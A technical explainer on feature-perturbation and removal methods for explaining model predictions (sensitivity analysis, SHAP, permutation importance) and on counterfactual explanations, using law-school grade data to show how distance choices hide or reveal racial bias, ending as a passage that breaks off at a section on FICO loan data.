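# Explaining black-box predictions by changing or removing features, and what counts as a small change

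## How changing or removing an input can explain a prediction

A predictive model takes a description of a case and returns a number or a label. A bank's model, for instance, takes an applicant's income, housing and credit history and returns a score. Many such models are black boxes, which means that outsiders can supply inputs and read the outputs but either cannot see the model's workings or cannot understand them. One family of methods explains a black box's predictions by changing or removing an input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs.

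Companies use these methods to find errors and to check whether a characteristic such as race affects a decision. Scientists train a model on data about a phenomenon and then explain the model, hoping to learn about the phenomenon. The two best-known methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the black box's outputs around one case. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) count more than 100,000 citations for the two methods combined.

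### The model and its features

The model is a function f, and the case is a list of feature values, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d). Income is a numeric feature, so the difference between two incomes has a definite size. Education level is ordered, since a degree ranks above a school certificate, but the gap between the two has no fixed size. Region and occupation are unordered categorical features, whose values are labels with no ranking. Race and sex are demographic features. A computer stores them like any other label, but they describe a person's social group, and people disagree about what it would mean to change one and keep the rest of the person the same.

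A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more feature values while the model stays fixed. For example, an analyst might add 1,000 to the applicant's income and measure how much the output f(x) changes. Sensitivity to a feature is the change in the output for a stated change in that feature.

Feature removal makes a feature's value unavailable to the model. Few models accept missing values, so the analyst has to simulate removal by substituting another value, averaging the model's predictions over randomly drawn values, or retraining the model without the feature. Changing or removing a feature produces an importance score, a number that summarises how much the feature matters. The score can be local, describing one prediction, or global, describing the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

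Rawal and colleagues list the assumptions behind methods that feed altered rows to a model. The analyst must be able to query the model with new rows, and the model must respond to made-up rows as it does to real ones. The output must also be continuous and must typically change when only a few features change. A system that outputs only yes or no fails the last condition, because most changes to a single feature leave the output the same.

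### From engineering: derivatives, steps and shares of variance

Engineers studied how changing a model's inputs affects its output well before anyone did this with machine-learning models. This practice, called sensitivity analysis, grew out of the statistical design of experiments and developed in the 1970s and 1980s as computing power became available. Hydrologists and nuclear-safety engineers use it, and the European Union requires it in policy assessment. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that explaining a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers redeveloped some of its tools without fully crediting the earlier work.

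The simplest tool is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂xⱼ, which is the rate at which the output changes as feature j changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. It describes the function at only one point, and it can mislead even when the feature is continuous. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, even though the output is 1 there and would be 0 if the input had stayed at its starting value.

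A one-factor-at-a-time test changes one input by a finite amount from its baseline, records the output, and resets the input before moving to the next. The result is easy to interpret because only one input has changed. But the test never changes two inputs together, so it misses interactions between them. Scholbeck and colleagues report the common criticism that it leaves important areas of the input space unexplored.

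Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, kept the single steps and randomised where they start. Morris had in mind computer simulations with many inputs, too complicated for mathematical analysis, where an engineer first wants to know which inputs have important effects at all. The basic quantity is the elementary effect of input j:

EEⱼ(x) = [f(x₁, …, xⱼ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ

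The analyst picks a random starting point, moves one input by the step Δ, then moves a second input while keeping the first at its new value, and continues until every input has moved once. With d inputs, this walk takes d + 1 runs of the model and yields one elementary effect per input. The analyst repeats the walk from other starting points and computes the average and standard deviation of each input's effects. A large average means the input is influential, while a large standard deviation means its effect depends on the starting point, either because the model's response to it is nonlinear or because it interacts with other inputs. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so analysts often average the absolute values.

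A step of 1 in pressure is not comparable to a step of 1 in thickness. In *morris*, the manual page of an R implementation, Pujol therefore urges users to rescale their inputs and warns that they may otherwise misinterpret factors of different orders of magnitude. pyDOE3's *Sampling Designs*, the manual of a Python library, likewise describes sample points on a scale from 0 to 1 for every input. After rescaling, one unit covers the full range from the lowest permitted value to the highest. The analyst sets those limits, and raising the upper limit for income from 200,000 to 500,000 makes income look more influential even though the model hasn't changed.

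Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, took a route that needs no step. Suppose every input varies at random over its range, independently of the others. The output then varies too, with some variance D. Sobol' proved that f splits into a constant, a piece for each input alone, a piece for each pair of inputs, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

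Each piece averages to zero over each of its own inputs, so the variances of the pieces add up to D. The first-order Sobol′ index, Sⱼ = Dⱼ / D, is the share of the output's variance from input j alone. The total index also includes the shares from all interactions involving j. Sobol′ (2001) works through a function with two strong inputs and six weak ones in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*. Each strong input has a first-order index of 0.329 and each weak one 0.021, while the interaction between the two strong inputs accounts for another 0.110 of the variance. The total index of each strong input is about 0.50.

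The same paper contains a second formula for the variance behind the total index. It equals half the mean squared change in the output when the analyst draws input j again and leaves the others alone:

Dⱼ(total) = ½ · E[(f(x) − f(x′))²], where x′ is x with a fresh value of xⱼ

Replacing an input's value with one drawn from a distribution doesn't require the change to be small or the values to have an order. The method therefore works for a categorical input such as region as well as a numeric one such as income. However, how often each value occurs then determines how much a feature can appear to matter, which creates other difficulties.

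### Three choices in removing a feature

Redrawing a feature's value comes close to removing the feature. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that three choices specify each of 26 existing removal-based explanation methods: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects. By recombining these independent choices, they built and compared more than 60 new methods.

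Take removal first. Let S be the set of features that stay, x_S their values, and F(x_S) the output with the rest gone. The main options are these:

- a stand-in value: F(x_S) = f(x_S, r), where r is zero, a mean or, in an image, a grey pixel
- random draws: F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], an average over missing values taken from the data at large
- matched draws: F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], an average over cases that share the known values
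- retraining: F(x_S) = f_S(x_S), where f_S is a new model that never had the other features

Random draws can pair values that never occur together, which forces the model to extrapolate. Matched draws avoid this but are hard to compute. Covert and colleagues still favour them in principle, arguing that no other way of averaging out features agrees with the axioms of probability. Retraining uses a different model for each set of features, so it describes the information in the data at least as much as the original model's behaviour.

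The behaviour under study can be a single prediction, u(S) = F(x_S), or the model's accuracy over a dataset, v(S) = −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)], where the loss ℓ measures error and Y is the true outcome. These can give different results for the same feature. For example, a feature that pushes predictions up and down at random has a large effect on them but doesn't improve accuracy.

The last choice is the summary. With d features there are 2^d possible sets S, far too many to show anyone. The cheapest summary removes one feature from the full set D and leaves the others in place:

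aⱼ = u(D) − u(D without j)

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees), uses this summary. The analyst measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles the values of one feature among the rows, and measures the error again:

PIⱼ = error with column j shuffled − error with the data intact

Shuffling a feature keeps its distribution but breaks its link with everything else, so it removes the feature by replacing its values with random draws. If the model's errors are pure noise and the features vary independently, shuffling feature j raises the squared error by exactly twice the variance Dⱼ(total) above. Drop-and-retrain importance also subtracts the original model's error, but from the error of a new model trained without feature j instead of the error after shuffling.

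Occlusion, a method from image recognition, sets a patch j of the picture to zero and records the change in one prediction, aⱼ = f(x) − f(x with patch j at zero). It is a local method for neural networks, whereas permutation importance is a global method for forests. In their lecture slides *Removal-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) compare the two and find that they differ in the first two choices but agree in the third, because each removes a single feature and leaves the rest.

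Taking out one feature at a time has a blind spot. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is 1, and both are. Replacing either with 0 changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, although the prediction would be 0 without the pair. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, deals with this by averaging over orders. Imagine adding the features one by one to an empty set and noting how much the expected prediction moves when feature j comes in. The movement depends on which features are already there, so SHAP takes the mean over all possible orders. That mean is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players:

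φⱼ = (1/d) Σ_S [u(S with j) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that lacks j, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. In the two-feature example, each feature gets ½. The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with every feature removed. Computing them takes a lot of time, so software samples the sets instead of going through them all. Even then, Rawal and colleagues put the default number of extra model runs per explained prediction at 500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

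| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | random draws (shuffling) | error over a dataset | one feature out |
| Drop-and-retrain importance | retraining | error over a dataset | one feature out |
| Occlusion | zeros | one prediction | one feature out |
| SHAP | random or matched draws | one prediction | Shapley value |

Researchers disagree about whether SHAP is a removal method. Rawal and colleagues also distinguish removing features from perturbing them, but they class SHAP and LIME as perturbation methods because both send altered rows to the model. Covert and colleagues class SHAP as a removal method because its altered values stand in for missing ones. Both descriptions are accurate, but the purpose of the altered values is the better guide to interpreting a score, because changing values and treating them as missing can rank the same features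 in opposite orders.

### A loan score with two rankings

A small invented example is enough to show it. A lender computes

score = 0.02 × income in thousands + 1 × owns home − 3 × past bankruptcy

where the last two features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant has an income of 50, no home and no bankruptcy, so the score is 1. Among all applicants the average income is 60, half own a home and 2% have been bankrupt.

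| Feature | Applicant | Average | Effect of flipping it, or of adding 1 to income | Effect of putting in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 0 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Owns home | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income (thousands) | 50 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The effects are given as absolute values. Bankruptcy ranks first by sensitivity but last by removal. Income ranks last by sensitivity, and home ownership ranks first by removal. The model is a simple sum and is fully known, so neither complexity nor estimation error causes the disagreement.

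The two columns are related by multiplication. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the general point that a sensitivity must be multiplied by the size of the input change to estimate the change in the output. Bankruptcy has a sensitivity of 3, but this applicant is only 0.02 from the average, so the effect is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. For an applicant with a bankruptcy on file, the distance would be 0.98 and the effect 2.94, the largest of the three. Bankruptcy's low rank therefore reflects how rare it is as well as its weight in the formula.

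For a linear score like this one, SHAP with random draws gives the same column, but with signs. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of explanation methods, derives the Shapley value as the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Here that gives −0.2 for income, −0.5 for the missing home and +0.06 for the clean record. These add up to −0.64, the difference between the applicant's score of 1 and the average score of 1.64.

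Income's rank in the sensitivity column is arbitrary because it depends on the unit the lender uses to record income. The effect of adding 1 falls to 0.00002 if the unit is a single unit of currency, and rises to 2, above home ownership, if the unit is a hundred thousand. The applicant and the lender's decisions are the same in each case. In the removal column, income stays at 0.2 whatever the unit, because the coefficient and the distance change by opposite factors, but the values in that column depend on who else is in the dataset.

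Ranking the features by how much they contribute to the variance of the score gives yet another order. If the features vary independently, home ownership contributes 0.25 and bankruptcy about 0.18. Income contributes 0.16 and ranks last if its standard deviation is 20 thousand, but it contributes 0.36 and ranks first if its standard deviation is 30 thousand.

Which ranking is right depends on what someone wants to know. An applicant who asks which single event would do the most damage should look at the 3. One who asks why the score is below average should look at the 0.5, because the sensitivities won't help with that question. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a similar regression example, in which methods that use the plain gradient (the list of partial derivatives) gave every linear feature a relevance close to one. The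 paper judges these methods unsuitable for showing a feature's effect on an individual prediction. No outside standard settles the matter in general. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that machine learning has no definition of a true feature importance, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

The vocabulary is also confusing. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) calls the response to an infinitesimal change "local" and the effect relative to a baseline "global", even when both concern a single prediction.

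### When a change has no size

Any ranking of features by sensitivity assumes which changes in different features are equal in size, whether or not the analyst has thought about it. Comparing changes in two numeric features is already awkward, and the conventional solution is to rescale them. The idea of a small change doesn't apply to categories such as postcode or race, but ranking them alongside income still assumes that a change of some size in income equals a change from one postcode or race to another.

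A derivative is the limit of the ratio of the change in output to the change in input as the input change shrinks toward zero. An analyst can raise income by 1,000, then 100, then 1, but there are no values between no bankruptcy and one bankruptcy. *Derivative-based Shapley value for global sensitivity analysis and machine learning explainability* (2023) states that derivative-based measures are available if the partial derivatives exist. Software can still differentiate a smooth formula with respect to a column of zeros and ones, and for the loan score it will return −3. That number is the rate of change for a tiny fraction of a bankruptcy, which no applicant can have. It matches the effect of a real bankruptcy if the formula is linear, but may be far from it if the formula is curved.

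The size of a change is even harder to measure for a feature with many labels. Numbering twelve regions from 1 to 12 imposes a false order and puts region 12 eleven steps away from region 1. Giving each region its own yes-or-no column avoids this, but every move between regions then changes two columns, so all moves look equally long, whether between neighbours or across the country.

Analysts can compare changes in different features in several ways. They can count a feature's full range as one unit, as in Morris's method, divide each change by a measure of the feature's spread, or replace the feature's value with an average or with random draws. Each method determines how much change in one feature counts as equal to a given change in another. That equivalence depends on the limits the analyst sets or on the mix of people in the data, not on the model f.

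*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to check an explanation of an automated decision. The explanation is a simple rule, and it is faithful if it gives the same answer as the AI system for the case in hand and for similar cases. An examiner can test whether the two still agree over "small perturbations of x (e.g. changing the race)", where x is the input. Changing only the race and rerunning the model is a clear operation, but it is unclear why the change counts as small. In a yes-or-no column, a change of race is the largest change possible, and the parenthesis gives no other measure by which it would be small.

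The way an examiner measures the size of a change affects whether an explanation passes. Suppose a lender's model uses race, but the explanation offered to an applicant mentions only income. If a change of race counts as small, the examiner tries it, finds that the model's answer can change while the answer given by the explanation's rule does not, and rejects the explanation. If it counts as large, the changed applicant falls outside the neighbourhood that the explanation has to cover, so the examiner never tests the case and the explanation passes.

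## Law-school grades: the nearest change that alters a decision, and race

To decide whether a change of race is small, an examiner needs a rule for measuring it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed one and tried it on a model that predicts law students' grades. They had European data-protection law in mind and wanted explanations that people could use without understanding the model. In their opening example, a bank tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearest changed input that would have produced a different output.

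"Nearest" is undefined until someone chooses a distance function, which measures how far a changed input is from the original. This function adds changes in grades, test scores and race into one number, so it also determines how much a change in each one counts.

### Searching for the nearest change

Let x be the person's recorded features, f the model and y′ the output the person would like to have. The search looks for the changed input x′ that solves

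min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second is the distance from the original. The procedure finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Once λ is very large, the penalty for missing the target outweighs any reduction in distance, so the solution is the closest input that reaches the target. The search can get stuck at a solution that is best only among nearby inputs, so Wachter and colleagues started each run from several random points and kept the best result.

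If race has no effect on the output, changing it increases the distance without bringing the output closer to the target, so the nearest x′ leaves race unchanged. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is therefore evidence that the model uses race. Wachter and colleagues draw this conclusion but warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race was irrelevant, and they give their own results with the law students as an example.

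### Five students, three distance functions

The Law School Admission Council collected the data in a 1991 survey at 163 American law schools, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). The experiment uses three features: the student's grade-point average before law school (GPA), entrance test score (LSAT) and race. LSAT scores in these data range from 11 to 48, and race is coded as 1 for black students and 0 for all others. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons predicts the first-year grade on a scale where 0 is the average. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students, so a good explanation method should reveal that bias.

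Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for each of five students to have a predicted grade of exactly 0, the average. Students 1 and 2 are above the average, so their counterfactuals describe how they could have done worse.

They first used the simplest distance function, the sum of squared differences, d = Σ (xₖ − x′ₖ)². Each triple below gives GPA, LSAT and race.

| Student | Recorded values | Predicted grade | Nearest change, race free to take any value | Nearest change, race held at 0 or 1 |
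|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 0.17 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 0.54 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | −0.77 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | −0.83 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | −0.57 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |

Anyone who compares two rows of the recorded values can already see the bias. Student 3, who is black, has a higher GPA than student 5 and almost ten more LSAT points, yet the network predicts a lower grade for student 3. A student who receives only their own explanation can't make that comparison.

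With race free to vary, the results are nonsense as descriptions of people. Student 1 would have to be 0.3 black, and student 5 would need a race of −1.0, as far on the other side of white as black is on this one. The squared distance explains why race moves so much. Suppose the model is roughly linear near the student, with slope wₖ for feature k, and the output has to change by Δ. If sₖ is the unit in which the distance function measures feature k, the cheapest set of changes is

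δₖ = Δ · wₖsₖ² / Σ wⱼ²sⱼ²

Here every sₖ is 1, so each feature moves in proportion to its slope. Changing race from 0 to 1 affects the prediction a lot and adding one LSAT point affects it very little, so race moves a lot and the LSAT score hardly at all.

Capping race between 0 and 1 would remove the negative values but not the fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept whichever solution was closer. This produced the last column of the table, in which changes to GPA replace the earlier changes to race. Student 2 would need a GPA of −1.6 and student 5 one of 8.4. The distance function treats one GPA point as equal to one LSAT point, although GPAs span a few points and LSAT scores span 37.

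Student 2's entry in that column breaks the rule of choosing the nearest solution. It cuts the GPA by 5.3 and the LSAT score by 2.1, a squared distance of about 32.5. But the free search reached the target with race at 0.9 and the other features nearly unchanged, so there must be a solution with race at exactly 1 and a squared distance of about 1. Either the second run missed that solution or the table leaves it out. A white student's explanation should therefore have shown the bias under the crudest of the three distance functions.

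The other two distance functions give each feature its own unit. One divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation before squaring it. The other adds up absolute differences, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

MADₖ = median of |xₖ − median(xₖ)|

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

| Student | Squared, by standard deviation: race free | The same, race at 0 or 1 | Absolute, by MAD: race free | The same, race at 0 or 1 |
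|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 2 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation brings the GPAs back to believable values, between 2.6 and 3.5 once race is fixed. The formula in the paper divides the squared difference by the standard deviation, but the results fit division by the variance, which is equivalent to dividing the difference by the standard deviation before squaring. Under the printed formula, changing student 2's race would add about 4 to the distance, while lowering the LSAT score by 14.9 points would add nearly 40, so the search should have changed race.

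With absolute distances scaled by MAD, GPA doesn't change. The second LSAT point adds as much distance as the first, so the shortest route to the target output is to change only the feature that moves the output most per unit of distance, the one with the largest |wₖ| · MADₖ. With a squared distance, the first small step in any feature adds almost no distance, which spreads the change over all of them. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that change few features because people can follow those more easily. They also preferred MAD to the standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect it. They called this distance function a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task.

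According to the final explanations, student 1 would have an average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 34.0, student 2 with 32.4 and student 5 with 34.9. Students 3 and 4 would need scores of 33.5 and 35.8 respectively, and would also have to be white. The same network made all five predictions, but race appears only in the explanations for the two black students.

### What a change of race costs

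Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, found a fault in the distance function of the experiment, which he had helped to design. The MAD of a yes-or-no feature is zero, except when the split is exactly 50 and 50, where it is not well defined but zero is still a possible answer. Take 100 students of whom 6 are black. The median of the race column is 0, so 94 students are at distance 0 from it and 6 are at distance 1, and the median of those distances is also 0. Dividing by this MAD would give any change of race an infinite distance, so no explanation could include one.

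Yet students 3 and 4 do change race in the final results, so the search must have used some other unit for that feature, which the account of the experiment doesn't state. A rough lower limit for the distance assigned to a change of race can be worked out from student 2. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) puts the median LSAT score at 37 and the quartiles at 33 and 41, so half the students are within 4 points of the median and the MAD is about 4. Student 2's fall of 15.6 points was therefore a distance of 3.9 units. A change of race would have produced nearly all the change in prediction this student needed, so the search must have counted it as close to 3.9 units or more.

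Russell replaced the MAD with the standard deviation for yes-or-no features. If a share p of the rows has the value 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so switching between 0 and 1 costs

price = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

standard deviations. At a prevalence of 50% the price is 2, at 6% it is about 4.2, and at 1% it is about 10. The formula is the same in both directions: a black student pays as much to become white as a white student pays to become black. The price depends only on how many people are in the smaller group, and neither the model nor the person has any part in it.

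To put this penalty on the same scale as the MADs of the other features, Russell multiplied the standard deviation by a constant k, which he gives as Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 1.48. But Φ⁻¹(3/4), the value below which three quarters of a standard normal distribution lie, is 0.674, and 1.48 is its reciprocal. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the median, so its MAD is 0.674 times its standard deviation. The R Project's documentation lists 1.48 as the factor that converts a MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation, the opposite of the conversion Russell needed.

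The difference matters, because it more than halves the price of changing race. With an LSAT MAD of 4, the prices come to this:

| Share of black students | Price in standard deviations | Equivalent in LSAT points, k = 0.674 | Equivalent in LSAT points, k = 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 12 | 5 |
| 6% | 4.2 | 25 | 11 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 60 | 27 |

Russell's results suggest that his program used the right constant and that only the printed number is wrong. For student 2, his method lists a 15.7-point fall in LSAT score ahead of a change of race. That order makes sense if changing race counts as much as changing the LSAT score by 25 points, but not if it counts as much as 11 points, unless the LSAT scores in his copy of the data were much more spread out, with a MAD above 5.5.

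The table also shows how much an explanation for one student can depend on the other students in the data. If half of them were black, and the model, student 2 and the spread of LSAT scores stayed the same, a change of race would count as 12 LSAT points. That is less than the 15.7-point fall, so student 2's nearest counterfactual would be a change of race. The order switches when roughly 17% of the students are black. At 1%, a change of race counts as more than the whole range of LSAT scores in the data, so it could never be nearer than a change in the LSAT score alone.

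Russell explains the 2017 results by noting that about 6% of the students were black, so the search penalised changes of race heavily and the bias could be detected only in the black students' explanations. He adds that if the bias had been slightly weaker, it might never have appeared, because changing the LSAT score would always have been the better option.

The distance added by changing race explains why race is missing for students 1 and 2, but not why it is present for students 3 and 4, since the same distance applies to them. A logistic regression that Russell trained on the same task shows why. It predicts a below-average grade for student 2 if race alone changes to black, even though student 2 has a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the highest in the data. Students 3 and 4 have lower GPAs, so no LSAT score in the data would bring them up to the average as long as they are black.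 The search therefore has to change their race, almost regardless of how much distance that adds. White students above the average can get down to it with a smaller change. When the bias is this severe, explanations for the people it harms have to include race. If the bias were moderate, those people could reach the average with a higher LSAT score, and their explanations would give that as the change to make.

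Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to using the data at all to decide how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. They suggest the money, time or effort that a change requires as a more sensible measure.

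For race, the right weight in that measure depends on what the applicant wants to know. An applicant who wants advice can't use an explanation that changes race, so the weight should be large enough to rule that change out. An applicant deciding whether to contest the decision needs to know whether race affected it. Barocas and colleagues point out that explanations built around the easiest changes may conceal a decision that depended largely on race, and may leave people believing that the outcome was in their control. A better estimate of the spread of the race column can't settle the weight, because the two applicants need different ones. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) keeps MAD for numeric features and counts any change of category as a distance of 1. This removes the effect of prevalence, but the value of 1 is just as much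 a choice.

### Several explanations instead of one

Russell's remedy was to leave the penalty high and offer more than one explanation. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended offering several, because a single counterfactual may point to something the person can't change, but they had no reliable way to produce a varied set.

Russell also replaced the search method. The 2017 procedure becomes unstable when λ is large, as its results show. With MAD scaling and race free to vary, student 5's supposed nearest change has an LSAT score of 35.8 and a race of 0.1. Fixing race at 0 gave a score of 34.9, a closer solution that the free search had missed. Russell used integer programming, which finds the exact minimum while restricting chosen variables to whole numbers. Race can then only be 0 or 1, without separate runs, and the same method handles the special codes common in credit data.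 It requires a linear model, so he used logistic regression instead of a neural network. He also required the new input only to cross the line between above and below average, not to land exactly on it, because switching a category can move a person well past the line.

Variety comes from a simple rule. After each explanation, the program forbids the changes it has just used and searches again. If a new prohibition leaves no solution, the program drops it, and it stops when an explanation repeats. The five students receive these results:

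| Student | Prediction | First explanation | Further explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above average | LSAT 33.9 | GPA 2.5; or black |
| 2 | above average | LSAT 32.3 | black |
| 3 | below average | LSAT 31.6 and not black | none |
| 4 | below average | LSAT 38.8 and not black | none |
| 5 | below average | LSAT 36.4 | none |

For students 1 and 2, the further explanations show that changing race alone would drop the prediction below average, which the first explanation did not show. This is stronger evidence that the model uses race than the black students' explanations provide, because those change race only together with the LSAT score. Russell rightly presents the further explanations as an improvement, because four of the five students can now see that the model uses race.

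Student 5 still can't see the effect of race. The only explanation offered is a higher LSAT score, although the formula gave race the same weight in this prediction as in the others. Counting a change of race as smaller, or listing more explanations, wouldn't help. Student 5 is white and below average, and the search looks for changes that raise the predicted grade. Becoming black would lower it, so no nearest route to the target includes that change. The student would be below average either way, but a black student with the same GPA would need a far higher LSAT score to reach the average. Even a complete list of the ways to reach a better outcome can omit a feature that is helping the person, so Wachter and colleagues' warning holds for diverse explanations as well.

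Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe this limit in general terms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. They distinguish necessary reasons, the parts of a case without which the decision would have been different, from sufficient reasons, new values that are enough to change it. They find that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for a single case. Student 5's new LSAT score of 36.4 is a sufficient reason because it is enough to change the outcome, but the outcome may also depend on other features.

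Russell advises shortening the list of explanations before offering it to consumers, since the later entries become unwieldy. Race appears in the third explanation for student 1, so showing only two would hide it again.

Papantonis and Belle (2022) show in *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* that the results of a counterfactual search can depend heavily on the person running it. They trained a random forest on law-school data to predict whether students would pass the bar exam, and explained its prediction for a white man with an LSAT score of 34 and a GPA of 3. The first counterfactual lowered his LSAT score to below 19.25 and left his race unchanged. Because this was a drop of about 15 points, they suspected that another factor might be affecting the prediction, so they required the LSAT score to stay above 25. The next counterfactual changed his race to black and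 lowered his GPA to below 1.95.

Papantonis and Belle followed up on this counterfactual by examining the paths in the forest. For male students with a GPA below 3, they found six paths to a predicted pass if the student was white and one if he was black. The counterfactual helped them find this disparity, but only after they had chosen a restriction with bias in mind. A student who received the first explanation would have had no reason to ask for the second and no way to impose the restriction.

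Companies may also want to hide some explanations of their decisions. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan model with five valid counterfactuals for a rejected woman. If the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest features, it raises her income and changes her gender. A lender that wants to hide this can declare a different distance function afterwards. If every numeric feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best explanation leaves her gender alone, at a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are standard, but the second favours changes in numeric features because any change of category adds a full unit of distance. Hinns and colleagues conclude that outside auditors can rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure, because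 explanations chosen honestly already vary so much.

### Asking about race directly

Someone who suspects that a model uses race can change only the race and rerun the model. This needs no distance function, so the rarity of black students in the data doesn't affect the result. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) makes the same distinction between counterfactual explanation methods, which focus on how a person can obtain a different outcome, and fairness tests, which check whether the prediction stays the same when a protected attribute changes.

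The stricter versions of that test also need a causal model of what else would differ in the person's life. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* acknowledges that an accurate one is hard to build in practice.

Even the simple version has to use the predicted grade, not just the verdict. In Russell's model, switching race alone changes the verdict only for students 1 and 2. Students 3 and 4 would still be below average as white students because they also need more LSAT points, and student 5 would be below average in either group. An auditor who saw only the verdicts would detect the effect of race for two of the five students, but with the predicted grades the auditor would detect it for all five, because a linear formula adds or subtracts the same amount for race whatever the other features are.

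Wachter and colleagues doubted that explanations of individual decisions were the right tool for this purpose, and expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias. PreCoF, a method described in *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), combines the two by generating counterfactuals for many people and comparing how often each feature changes in different groups. Among the five law students, race changes in both of the black students' final explanations and in none of the others, which no student could tell from their own explanation. However, PreCoF counts bias as explicit only when the counterfactuals change the sensitive feature and nothing else. The explanations for students 3 and 4 would not qualify, because each also includes a higher LSAT score.

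## Home-equity loans: putting numbers and categories on one scale

Race was the only category in the law-school data, and it had two values. In credit files, one column can hold both numbers and categories. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released such a dataset for its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, it contains real applications for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, secured on the applicants' homes. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski, in *Heloc credits*, count 10,459 applications and 23 features. The task is to predict whether an applicant will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The 5,459 applicants who did are labeled "bad", and the other 5,000 are labeled "good".

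One of the features is the number of months since the applicant last missed a payment. It contains ordinary counts such as 7 and 8, but also three codes:

- −7: condition not met, which here means no missed payment on record
- −8: no usable trades, meaning no credit accounts from which to tell
- −9: no bureau record

### Codes that look like numbers

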